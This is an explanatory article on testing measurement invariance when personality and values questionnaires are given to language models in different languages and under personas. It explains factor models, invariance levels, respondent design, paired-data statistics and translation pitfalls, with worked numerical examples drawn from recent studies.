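# Measurement invariance testing of language model questionnaire answers across languages and personas

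## How a questionnaire score can change without the trait changing

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it works the same way in every group that answers it. Psychologists test for this before they compare, for example, the average agreeableness of adults in two countries, because a difference between the averages can come from the people or from the questionnaire. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in several languages and often with an instruction to answer as a particular character, or persona. The scores often change with the language or persona, and as with people, it is uncertain whether the change comes from the trait or from how the questionnaire works.

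In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (April 2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in Chinese and in English. On the whole, the models scored lower on agreeableness in Chinese. Two runs of a model in the same language were more alike than two runs in different languages, so run-to-run noise is a poor explanation. A model's lower average in Chinese could mean that its Chinese answers really express less agreeableness, or that some of the Chinese statements draw lower answers from any respondent, however agreeable, and the average alone can't show which.

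Similar gaps go back at least to GPT-3. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) found that the model's personality scores differed significantly across nine questionnaire languages, and suggested that this might indicate several sub-personalities. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), scores on the Russian version of an extraversion scale were on average 8.2% higher than on the English version. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports means for 829 simulated people on short scales from 0 to 6, with extraversion at 2.26 in English and 3.23 in Slovak. The same table shows a much larger gap on the Lie scale, which counts improbable claims to virtue. The mean was 5.89 in English and 0.61 in Spanish, but according to a note, the Spanish Lie scores are inverted. Reversing them changes 0.61 to 5.39, so nearly all of the five-point difference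 came from the direction of scoring.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT showed a more interdependent social orientation in Chinese than in English. They interpreted this as a cultural tendency of the model. According to MIT Sloan, each measure was based on 100 answers per language, and Baidu's model ERNIE behaved similarly. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight models on larger sets of newly written items and found that the prompt language had little overall effect. Much of the disagreement is about whether the averages differ at all. Whether the items work the same way in both languages is a separate question, and answering it requires a model of how answers are produced.

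### Items, keys and questionnaires

Most of these questionnaires consist of Likert items, which are statements with ordered answers, typically from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reproduces two agreeableness items from the Big Five Inventory. One describes a person who "is helpful and unselfish with others", the other a person who "tends to find fault with others". Agreeing with the first indicates more agreeableness, while agreeing with the second indicates less, so the second is called a reverse-keyed item. Scorers flip the answer to a reverse-keyed item by subtracting it from 6, so a 2 on finding fault becomes a 4 on agreeableness. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) state this rule for their own data in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. The scale score is the mean of all the items after flipping.

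Three questionnaires recur in work on language models.

- The BFI-2 is the revised Big Five Inventory. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which uses a Chinese version, describes it as 60 items on a five-point scale, twelve for each of five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness).
- The IPIP, or International Personality Item Pool, is a public stock of personality statements. Its 50-item set of Big Five markers is the one that Shao and colleagues used.
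- The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory through short descriptions of people, and respondents rate on six points how much each person resembles them. The version in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) has 40 portraits for ten values; the revised version in *AI and My Values* (2026) has 57, three for each of 19 values.

Each portrait in the revised PVQ names something that matters to the person described, such as "It is important to him never to annoy anyone" (as printed in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, 2024). A higher rating therefore always counts towards the value being measured. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, which greatly affects what an invariance test on it can detect.

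Models are more likely than people to decline an item or give an answer that no scorer can map to an option. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer for 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese, and they averaged the remaining valid answers. The English and Chinese averages can therefore be based on partly different items. The equations that follow assume that every respondent has answered every item.

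### The factor model

For one respondent and one item, the factor model says

x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the answer and η (eta) is the respondent's level on the latent trait, the unobserved quantity that the items are meant to measure. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The loading λ (lambda) is the amount by which the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The residual ε (epsilon) collects everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero. With an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 1, a respondent half a unit up the trait has an expected answer of 3.5. The respondent may be a model, a persona or a single run of a model, and a group is a set of respondents who answer under one condition, such as one prompt language.

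Answers are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a straight line can only approximate them. A version of the model designed for ordered categories replaces the intercept with thresholds, the points at which the answer changes from one number to the next. The logic is the same, but the linear version is easier to follow.

Now average both sides over a group. The intercept and the loading are constants within the group, the residuals average out, and the average of η is the group's latent mean, κ (kappa). What remains is

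mean of x = τ + λκ

Subtracting the mean in group 1 from the mean in group 2, and rearranging, gives

difference in means = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₁ + λ₂(κ₂ − κ₁)

An item's mean score can differ between two groups because of a difference in the item's intercept, its loading, or the groups' latent means. Only a difference in latent means is a change in the trait. The intercept changes when the item becomes easier or harder to agree with at the same trait level, and the loading changes when the item becomes more or less sensitive to the trait. Suppose both groups have a latent mean of 0.4 for agreeableness, and an item has the same intercept in both languages but a loading of 1.0 in English and 0.5 in Chinese. The item's mean is then 0.2 lower in Chinese, even though mean agreeableness is the same in both groups.

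A latent trait has no natural zero, and analysts usually place the zero at the first group's mean. This makes κ₁ equal to 0, so the middle term becomes 0 and the same drop of 0.2 appears as a difference between intercepts. When the loadings differ, the size of an intercept difference therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, which is why analysts test loadings before intercepts.

In the model, the covariance of two items within a group is the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait, so it does not depend on the intercepts or the latent mean. If every Chinese item became easier to agree with by the same amount, the correlations between items would not change. Neither would Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, because it depends only on variances and covariances. A scale can therefore have excellent reliability in both languages even if its mean has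 shifted for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### What invariance requires

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the general definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take it up for language models. A set of items is measurement invariant if

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of the answers and g is the group. Once the trait level is fixed, the group makes no further difference to the answers. Two sets of personas with exactly the same agreeableness, one answering in English and the other in Chinese, should choose option 4 on a given item equally often. The definition places no restriction on the trait itself: the Chinese group may be far less agreeable on average, and the questionnaire may still be perfectly invariant.

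Researchers cannot observe η, so they cannot check the definition directly. Instead, they fit the factor model to both groups and test which of its parameters can be equal across the groups. They do this in steps, each adding one set of equalities to those before it.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The grouping of the items, but no amounts |
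| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (or thresholds) | Latent means |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Observed scores, including their spread and their correlations |

Researchers use fit indices, numbers that summarise how well a statistical model reproduces the data, to judge whether a given set of equalities is acceptable. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) likewise allows comparisons of path coefficients under metric invariance and of latent means under scalar invariance, the two middle levels. A path coefficient is a slope, such as the rise in a language model's rate of apologising for each extra unit of agreeableness. Adding a constant to every answer changes the mean but not the slope, so comparing means requires equal intercepts, while comparing slopes does not.

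Strict invariance matters for anyone using raw scores. If the residuals are larger in Chinese, Chinese scores vary more and correlate less with other variables, even when trait levels and loadings are identical. Within the factor model, strict invariance is equivalent to Meredith's definition when the residuals are normally distributed. Scalar invariance is the level needed to tell whether a trait has shifted between languages.

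Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared human answers to Big Five items with those of "digital twins", models that receive a person's earlier survey answers and then answer in that person's place. They used a network version of the same sequence of tests, with clusters of connected items in place of factors. On one inventory, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five clusters however much information it had about the person, while the other models often reproduced them only partly. No comparison between humans and twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. A difference in average neuroticism between people and their twins would therefore have no clear meaning in such data.

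That result compares people with models and does not carry over to comparisons between languages, because a questionnaire may work differently for humans and GPT-5.4 but identically for GPT-5.4 in two languages. Sühr and colleagues raise the deeper objection that traits defined by differences between humans may be ill-defined for a language model. This objection is serious for anybody who wants to call a model agreeable. It has less force against a comparison between two prompt languages, where η need only be some common dimension along which the respondents differ. Invariance alone cannot establish what to call that dimension.

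### One scale mean, three explanations

For example, a scale might have four items, all keyed the same way and with a loading of 1. Every item has a mean of 3.0 in English, so with the English latent mean set to zero, every English intercept is also 3.0. In a second language the scale mean is 3.2. This higher mean could arise in at least three ways.

| | English | Case A: the trait rises | Case B: one item changes | Case C: every item changes |
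|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Item 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Item 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Item 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Scale mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In case A, the latent mean is 0.2 higher and the items work as before, so each item mean is 3.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. The model is more agreeable in the second language only in this case.

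In case B the trait is unchanged, but the intercept of item 4 is 0.8 higher. This could happen if a translator rendered "helpful and unselfish" with a phrase closer to "helpful". Agreeing with the milder statement takes less agreeableness, so the item's expected score rises at every level of the trait.

In case C the trait has not changed either, but every intercept is 0.2 higher. A translated answer label might cause this if the word for "agree" is a little weaker than its English counterpart and so is chosen more often on every item. A response style, such as a general tendency to agree in one language, would have the same effect.

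With enough respondents, a test of scalar invariance can distinguish case B from case A quite easily. The test holds the intercepts at 3.0 in both languages, so the second language's latent mean must account for all four of its item means. In case A, a latent mean of 0.2 reproduces them exactly. In case B, no value does. The least-squares estimate is again 0.2, which predicts 3.2 for every item and misses the first three by 0.2 and the fourth by 0.6. This misfit indicates that something other than a shift in the trait has occurred.

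Identifying which item changed requires an extra assumption. The means in case B fit perfectly if item 4 alone has changed and the trait has not. They fit equally well if the trait has risen by 0.8 and the other three items have each become harder to endorse by 0.8. Most people will find a change in one item more plausible than equal changes in three, and they are probably right, but the data show only that item 4 changed relative to the others.

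Case C is worse because collecting more answers cannot reveal the error. A latent mean of 0.2 with intercepts of 3.0 predicts the same four item means as a latent mean of 0 with intercepts of 3.2. The predicted covariances are also the same, since they do not depend on either quantity. The two descriptions therefore fit any data set equally well. The scalar test passes, and an analyst who trusts that result reports a trait shift of 0.2 when only the intercepts changed.

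A trait shift looks exactly like a set of intercept shifts proportional to the loadings. If every loading is 1, those intercept shifts are equal. Unequal loadings make it possible in principle to tell a trait shift from an equal shift in every intercept, but the difference can be small. Suppose the loadings are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and every intercept rises by 0.2. The best-fitting latent mean is then about 0.196, and the largest gap between the fitted and actual item means is only about 0.04 of a scale point. Detecting a gap that small would take a large, clean sample.

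Reverse-keyed items help distinguish a change in the trait from a change in readiness to agree. Suppose that items 3 and 4 are reverse-keyed, with English means of 3.0 as before. A real rise in the trait moves their raw answers down to 2.8 and those of items 1 and 2 up to 3.2. A greater readiness to agree moves all four raw answers up to 3.2, so after flipping, items 3 and 4 are at 2.8 and the scale mean is back at 3.0. This matters for language models because *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes much of the apparent consistency in their answers to response bias. However, mixed keying does not protect against a shift that follows the key, such as a stronger tendency in one language to choose whichever answer sounds nicer. The PVQ keys every portrait the same way, so it does not allow this comparison.

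### Equal scores and uneven shifts

The trait can also change without changing the scale score. If the trait falls by 0.2 while the intercept of item 4 rises by 0.8, the item means are 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 and 3.6, and the scale mean is 3.0, exactly as in English. A null result such as the one Sun and Wang report is therefore good evidence that the averages barely moved in their experiments, but weaker evidence that the items worked identically. Equal averages can also arise without any trait at all. If a scale has as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones, a respondent that gives the same answer to every item scores 3.0 after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped, whichever answer it gives.

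Uneven changes across items also do not show, by themselves, whether the trait changed. A genuine trait shift of 0.2 moves an item with a loading of 1.8 by 0.36 but an item with a loading of 0.2 by only 0.04, so its effects can also be concentrated in some items. Shao and colleagues found that the effects of switching between Chinese and English were concentrated in a subset of the items. This looks like case B, but the loadings are needed to distinguish it from a trait shift. Shao and colleagues compared the answers item by item without adjusting for a latent trait, and they explicitly decline to call the differences differential item functioning, the usual name for an item that works differently in two groups at the same trait level.

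Comparisons between models have the same limit. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular test of political position, in English, Spanish and French. Relative to English, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and the axis, although some of the reversed pairs had been close together in English. If translation had shifted every model's score equally, the rankings would not have changed, so the language must have moved some models more than others. The models' politics may shift by different amounts, or the same translated statement may work differently for different models. The researchers ran no latent-variable test of invariance, so they treat the scores as results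 for a given language and instrument.

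## Deciding who the respondents are and what defines a group

Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents. If every respondent has the same trait level, the trait produces no covariance between the items, and the researcher cannot estimate its loadings. Human respondents already differ, but with a language model the researcher has to decide where the differences will come from.

Asking one model the same questions many times is the easiest option, but it may produce very little variation. For their position paper, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 60 items of the BFI-2 100 times at temperature 1.0, where the model samples answers at random from its own probabilities. The scored answer never changed on 18 items, so they had to drop these before the analysis. The alternatives are to ask many models or to ask one model to play many personas, and a factor means something different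 in each case.

| Respondents | What a factor describes | Question the data can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Sampling noise, or the effect of earlier answers on later ones | How stable are this model's answers in each language? |
| Many models | Differences between models | Do models differ from one another in the same way in both languages? |
| Many personas played by one model | The model's picture of how people differ | Does this model express the same differences between people through the same items in both languages? |

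### Repeated runs of one model

If a researcher sends each item to the model in a separate request and keeps the prompt and settings fixed, the seventh answer to item 1 has no connection to the seventh answer to item 2. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes such repeated answers as potentially independent draws from the model's output distribution. Independent draws have zero covariance, so any factor found in them is due to chance, however many runs the researcher collects.

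Answers to different items can become correlated when the whole questionnaire is given in one conversation. In the GPT-4 experiment, each new item followed the earlier items and GPT-4's answers to them. If a run happens to start with strong agreement on a sociability item, later answers may stay consistent with that first answer, and a factor would then reflect this carry-over.

Greedy decoding removes even the noise, because the model always takes the most probable next word and its output is therefore deterministic (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). *Measured or Real?* (2026), which concerns benchmark scores, handles deterministic scoring by varying the prompt, so that each replicate combines one wording of the instructions with one order of the answer options. Applied to a questionnaire, this method would show which items' answers change together when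 the prompt changes. That is useful for judging how robust a score is, but such a shared change is hard to interpret as a trait.

### Many models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores. The component correlated at 0.93 in absolute size with the score from HEXACO, a personality inventory, and at 0.91 with the score from a questionnaire about socially desirable answering. Items about inner experience tended towards one end of the component, and socially desirable items towards the other. The researchers interpreted the component partly as a difference in how readily models attribute experiences to themselves, but this interpretation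 is incomplete, because in their analysis six rated properties of the items explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component.

A factor from such data may therefore have little to do with the trait the questionnaire names. It could still be invariant across languages if the models that claim an inner life in English also claim one in Chinese through the same items. The latent mean difference would then be an average over the chosen models and would not show how much GPT-5.4 had changed.

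There are also few models that can serve as independent respondents. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard but note that many derive from very few pre-trained models. Models with a shared origin can still answer differently. On a component where scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

Researchers can also create a population from a single model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts, examples and further training to produce 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models, and factor-analysed each set separately. All three factors recurred in every base model with a congruence of at least 0.92, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.58 for random data. A congruence of 1 means two sets of loadings are proportional. Congruence is a weaker requirement than metric invariance,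 because doubling every loading in one group leaves it unchanged. It also ignores intercepts.

### Many personas played by one model

With personas, the variation comes from the prompt. The model answers once as a retired nurse, once as a young stockbroker, and so on, and a factor describes which answers vary together across these personas. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports studies in which simulated data sets reproduced human factor structures but were unreliable for individuals.

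Personas are useful for comparing languages because one can write hundreds of them while keeping the model the same. However, the results describe how the model portrays characters. A higher latent mean for agreeableness in Chinese would indicate that the model plays the same characters as more agreeable in Chinese, but not how it answers without an assigned character.

A persona's text can largely determine a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including the respondent's ratings of 21 values, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions in character. A regression on the attributes explained 19.2% of the variance in the real respondents' answers, compared with 69.5% for Gemini and 73.1% for GPT-5-mini.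 The models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated, varying along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

For each question, both models relied on the persona attributes that resembled it. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, the persona's attitude to following rules accounted for 67.3% of the variation that the persona explained. Such shares measure only association, so Suchecki and Florès also ran an experiment with 1,000 personas, withholding the three most important attributes for each question. The variation explained by the persona fell by about half.

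This affects what a persona should contain. If the prompt says that a character is kind and helpful, comparing answers to the item "is helpful and unselfish with others" across languages largely tests whether the model can copy a stated trait in both. Biography, occupation and circumstances leave more for the model to infer. The correlations between traits also depend on how the personas are written. If most of the helpful characters are also hard-working, agreeableness and conscientiousness will correlate in the answers for that reason alone. Using the same characters in both languages at least keeps this influence constant. The experiments used only English prompts, so they don't show whether a persona determines the answers as strongly in other languages.

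### When a persona is a respondent and when it is a group

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek's chat model take a 120-item personality questionnaire 300 times as each of five characters. Each persona is a group, and its runs are the respondents. When they repeated the procedure with shortened descriptions, the spread across runs was larger for all five characters. For one character, the coefficient of variation was 0.338 with the short description and 0.245 with the full one. Adding detail to a persona thus removes some of the already small variation between repeated runs. Suchecki and Florès instead used personas as respondents, each supplying one set of answers in the main study.

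To compare "Saudi" and "American" personas, an invariance test needs several hundred Saudi personas who differ in age, education, work, family and outlook, and an equally varied set of American personas. Asking a model 500 times to answer as a Saudi gives 500 runs of one vague character. The runs may differ by chance, but they contain none of the differences between Saudis, as the model portrays them, that the loadings should describe.

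Researchers can reasonably build the families in two ways. They can write one set of characters and change only the nationality, which isolates the effect of the label but produces some unlikely people. They can also match each family to the make-up of its real population, for example by copying survey respondents, but the group difference then includes differences in age, schooling and everything else the personas mention. The label itself may have little effect in a detailed persona. In the European data, country accounted for 32.3% of the predictable variation in human answers but only 8.9% in GPT-5-mini's answers, where the listed values accounted for 69.9%.

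### The same personas in two languages

Studies that compare two languages normally give the model the same personas in both. A persona that scores as agreeable in English will usually score as agreeable in Chinese, so the two sets of answers correlate. Ordinary multigroup CFA assumes that the groups contain unrelated respondents, so its standard errors are wrong for paired data.

The size of the error is easiest to see with simple means. If n personas answer in both languages, with standard deviation s in each and a correlation of r between the two scores, the standard error of the mean difference is

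√(2s²(1 − r) / n)

The formula for independent groups leaves out the factor (1 − r). With 200 personas, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8, the correct standard error is 0.027, but the independent-groups formula gives 0.060. A shift of 0.08 is 3 standard errors from zero using the first value and 1.3 using the second, so an analyst who ignores the pairing would probably miss it.

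The solution is to treat the data as one group of personas measured twice. Each persona has a trait level in English and another in Chinese, and the model estimates the covariance φ (phi) between them. Every item appears twice, with its own loading and intercept in each language. Writing λ for English loadings and λ′ for Chinese ones, the covariances across languages are

item 1 in English with item 1 in Chinese: λ₁λ₁′φ + θ₁

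item 1 in English with item 2 in Chinese: λ₁λ₂′φ

The extra term θ₁ (theta) is the covariance between the two residuals of item 1. Personas make this term hard to leave out, because a character who volunteers at a food bank will score high on "is helpful and unselfish with others" in both languages, beyond what the character's general agreeableness predicts. Without the term, the model has to attribute this overlap to the trait, so it fits worse and may make the trait seem more stable across languages than it is.

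The invariance steps are the same as before, except that the equality constraints now apply between the two versions of each item. Models can also be paired if the same ones answer in both languages, as can Saudi and American personas that differ only in the label. Repeated runs without a persona can't be paired, because the seventh English run is no more closely related to the seventh Chinese run than to any other.

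### Sample size and dependence

A scale of 12 items in two languages gives 24 variables. With one loading per language fixed to set the unit of the trait, the paired model has 85 free parameters before any equalities are imposed. Shao and colleagues tested nine models, which is too few for this analysis because the answers of nine models can vary along at most eight dimensions. Fifty models is still a small sample. Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis only where the models with complete answers outnumbered the items, and otherwise used principal components, a simpler way of summarising variation. Several hundred distinct personas is a more sensible aim.

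More runs of the same personas are a poor substitute for more personas. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Suppose K personas each answer R times, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between personas. For estimating a mean, the data are then worth

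KR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini everything three times for 1,000 personas and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.825. At that value, 200 personas with one run each are worth 200 answers. With ten runs each they are worth 237, and with fifty runs, or 10,000 answers in all, they are worth 241. No number of runs will take the figure above 242.

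The intraclass correlation is different from how often answers repeat. For interest in politics, two runs of the same persona agreed 92.1% of the time, the highest rate of any question, yet the intraclass correlation was the lowest at 0.645. In the main study, GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas. When nearly every persona gets the same answer, agreement between runs is high, but there is little difference between personas to measure.

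Pooling runs also changes what a factor means, because the covariances then mix differences between models with differences between runs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treated 15 runs from each of 25 models as 375 observations in an exploratory factor analysis of 240 items. Twenty-five models can differ along at most 24 dimensions, so any further dimensions in the data must come from differences between runs.

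Averaging the runs of each persona or model before fitting the factor model is usually simplest. Shao and colleagues did this when comparing providers, which left nine models as the units of analysis. Lin recommends averaging when the target is the summary for each cluster of answers. Otherwise he suggests multilevel models or standard errors that allow for clustering, with corrections when there are few clusters.

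Even when the personas are truly distinct, a large sample can lead a researcher to reject invariance over small differences. The usual test of equal intercepts is a chi-square test. If the intercepts are almost but not exactly equal, the expected value of the test statistic is roughly its degrees of freedom plus the number of respondents multiplied by the misfit, which does not depend on sample size. For 12 items, the test has 11 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 19.7. With a misfit of 0.005, the expected value is 13.5 for 500 personas and 61 for 10,000, so the larger study will almost certainly reject invariance even though the intercepts differ by the same amount in both. Since anyone with a modest budget can generate 10,000 personas, the researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, fix the number of personas, and report the size of the differences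 as well as their significance.

### Humans against models, and a model against itself

Much of the criticism of personality tests for language models concerns comparisons with people. In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare such testing to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate test items on a particular human population, and Sühr and colleagues argue that neither the calibration nor the trait necessarily carries over to a language model. Similar average scores don't show that they do, because human averages often lie near the middle of the scale, and very simple answering habits also produce averages there. They therefore call for tests designed for AI, based on dimensions along which AI systems differ.

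Sühr and colleagues work through the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a human sample, the item had a standardised loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in answers. In the 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. They conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality.

The two loadings are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they look, though it may still be right. A standardised loading depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait, and 100 runs of one model may differ very little. With the same unstandardised loading and residual variance as in people, the item's standardised loading would still drop to 0.25 if the trait's standard deviation among runs were about a third of the human one. The paper calls it disputable to treat a model as a population, and lists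 whether to treat a model as an individual or a population among the field's open problems.

As with the digital twins, GPT-4 could fail a comparison with people and still pass one between languages, which only requires its English loadings to match its Chinese ones. Lin's guidance makes a similar distinction. He requires equal intercepts or thresholds for direct comparisons of human and model scores. He considers invariance inapplicable to studies of a single model, but adds that it may be needed when researchers compare several models, versions or systematically varied sets of prompts. Personas answering in two languages fit that last description well.

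The human comparison is still relevant because the reason it fails can affect whether languages can be compared. A comparison between languages can go ahead if the items share a factor in the model's answers, even if their loadings differ from those in people, but not if there is no common factor to compare. Sühr and colleagues (2023) ran no multigroup CFA because no model's answers fitted the human factor structure acceptably.

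Bai and colleagues have the opposite objection to factor analysis. They want to measure whether simulated characters are becoming more like real people, and they consider CFA too sensitive to show gradual progress. Even human populations often fail invariance tests when compared with each other, so they expect simulated ones to fail for a long time, whether or not the simulation is improving. They call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to read loadings or invariance as a sign of a model's ability. They are right about human populations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a widely used index of emancipative values that lacks invariance across countries.

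This is a persuasive argument about measuring progress, because a pass-or-fail test shows little about whether a simulation has improved from very poor to fairly poor. But a researcher who compares English with Chinese only needs the items to measure the characters in the same way in both languages. The characters don't have to be realistic, because the researcher isn't grading the model. Bai and colleagues also consider only simulated humans, not the personality of the models themselves, so their objection doesn't apply to studies that use models as respondents.

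## Preparing the questionnaire and collecting the answers

Comparing languages requires questionnaires that differ only in language, but almost every step of preparing them can introduce another difference. If this difference affects only a few items, the procedure alone can make the invariance test fail (false non-invariance). If it shifts all the items together, as in case C above, the test can pass even though something other than the trait has changed the scores (false invariance).

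### Translating the items and answer labels

A published translation that psychologists have already tested on people is usually the best starting point. If none exists, the researcher has to make one and usually checks it by back-translation, in which a second translator turns the new version back into the original language for comparison with the original. *Development of a method and an assessment construct for person-centered translation* warns that this cannot ensure equivalence. A word-for-word Chinese translation of "finds fault with others" might translate back perfectly and still sound odd to a Chinese reader. If the second translator is a language model, it might also turn a bad translation back into the correct English item from memory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four popular inventories and found that they could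 accurately recall the items.

The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 recommendations but, according to *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, don't specify the exact translation steps. TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation) does. *The Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI)* describes using it to produce a German version of that questionnaire. Two translators independently translated the instructions, items and answer scales, then reviewed both drafts with two other experts. An outside adjudicator settled the remaining disagreements, and a few experts and laypeople tried out the result. Evidence that TRAPD produces better questionnaires is still limited, according to *Translating best practice into real practice*, and small teams may struggle to follow every step.

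Many studies of language models translate the questionnaire by machine and spot-check the results. Vashisht, Ward and Muehlhausen (2026), in *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L*, found that four services' translations of a health questionnaire into five European languages were mostly close in meaning to the official versions. The worst deviations were mostly in headings, abstract health concepts and short phrases that depend on context.

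Answer labels are also short phrases whose meaning depends on context. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) translated a personality questionnaire into nine languages for *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. Google Translate rendered "a little agree" as the Korean for "hardly agree", an error they noticed and corrected. A mistranslated label affects every item, as in case C, so the scalar test may miss it. The labels therefore deserve at least as much checking as the items.

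A model may have memorised the published version of a questionnaire, and the contamination tests covered only English items. If it has memorised the English version better than the Chinese one, its English answers may be more consistent, which would make the English loadings larger. Repeating the study with paraphrased items in both languages would help show whether memorisation affects the loadings.

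### The language and wording of the instructions

Most researchers translate the instructions and labels along with the items. Leaving them in English keeps them constant, but the prompt then mixes two languages, and the English text may make the Chinese answers more like the English ones. This could hide a real change in the trait as well as a change in the items.

Translating the instructions is also risky, because a model's answers can be very sensitive to them. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested five personas, using five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the items and the answer-option symbols. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols changed the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did. Two equivalent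 prompts typically produced answers about half a step to a full step apart on the five-point scale. Larger models may be less sensitive, but two translations of an instruction are unlikely to be closer in meaning than two English versions of it.

In their English prompt, Shao and colleagues told the model not to role-play, but in the Chinese prompt they told it not to play a human. This small difference may be harmless, but any effect would apply to every item and could therefore produce false invariance. Using several versions of the instructions in each language, with the same option symbols throughout, makes the result less dependent on the wording of one sentence.

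### One item at a time or all together

When the respondents are personas, it is usually better to send each item in a separate request with the persona's description. The answers still correlate because they share that description. In a single conversation, earlier answers influence later ones, so neighbouring items correlate for reasons other than the trait, and the expected factors may fit badly. If this influence is stronger in one language, the loadings may differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the items, which produces false non-invariance.

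Asking many items together can also shift all the scores. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*). When the batch size rose from one item to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits rose by between 0.73 and 0.96. When shown five items, GPT-4 could tell over 90% of the time that they came from a personality survey. Telling it this explicitly changed its scores about as much as asking five items at once.

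These experiments date from 2023, and current models may react differently. But if a model identifies the test more easily in English than in Chinese, batching would make its English answers more socially desirable across the whole questionnaire. This shift follows the keying of the items, so it can look just like a change in the trait.

### Option order and how to read the answer

Models may favour an answer because of its position in the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The base model was small, which may explain the size of the effect. In *R.U.Psycho?*, reversing the options of a depression questionnaire significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model but slightly raised those of a Qwen model. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender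 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction of a Likert scale mostly made no significant difference to how closely models' answers matched human ones.

The order of the answer options can also have different effects in different languages. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wording, language, option labels and option order. Only 77 gave outlying personality scores, and nearly all of these were in Arabic or Chinese, used numbers as labels, and listed the options from agreement to disagreement. A researcher who used only that format could find a difference between English and Chinese that disappears when the order is reversed.

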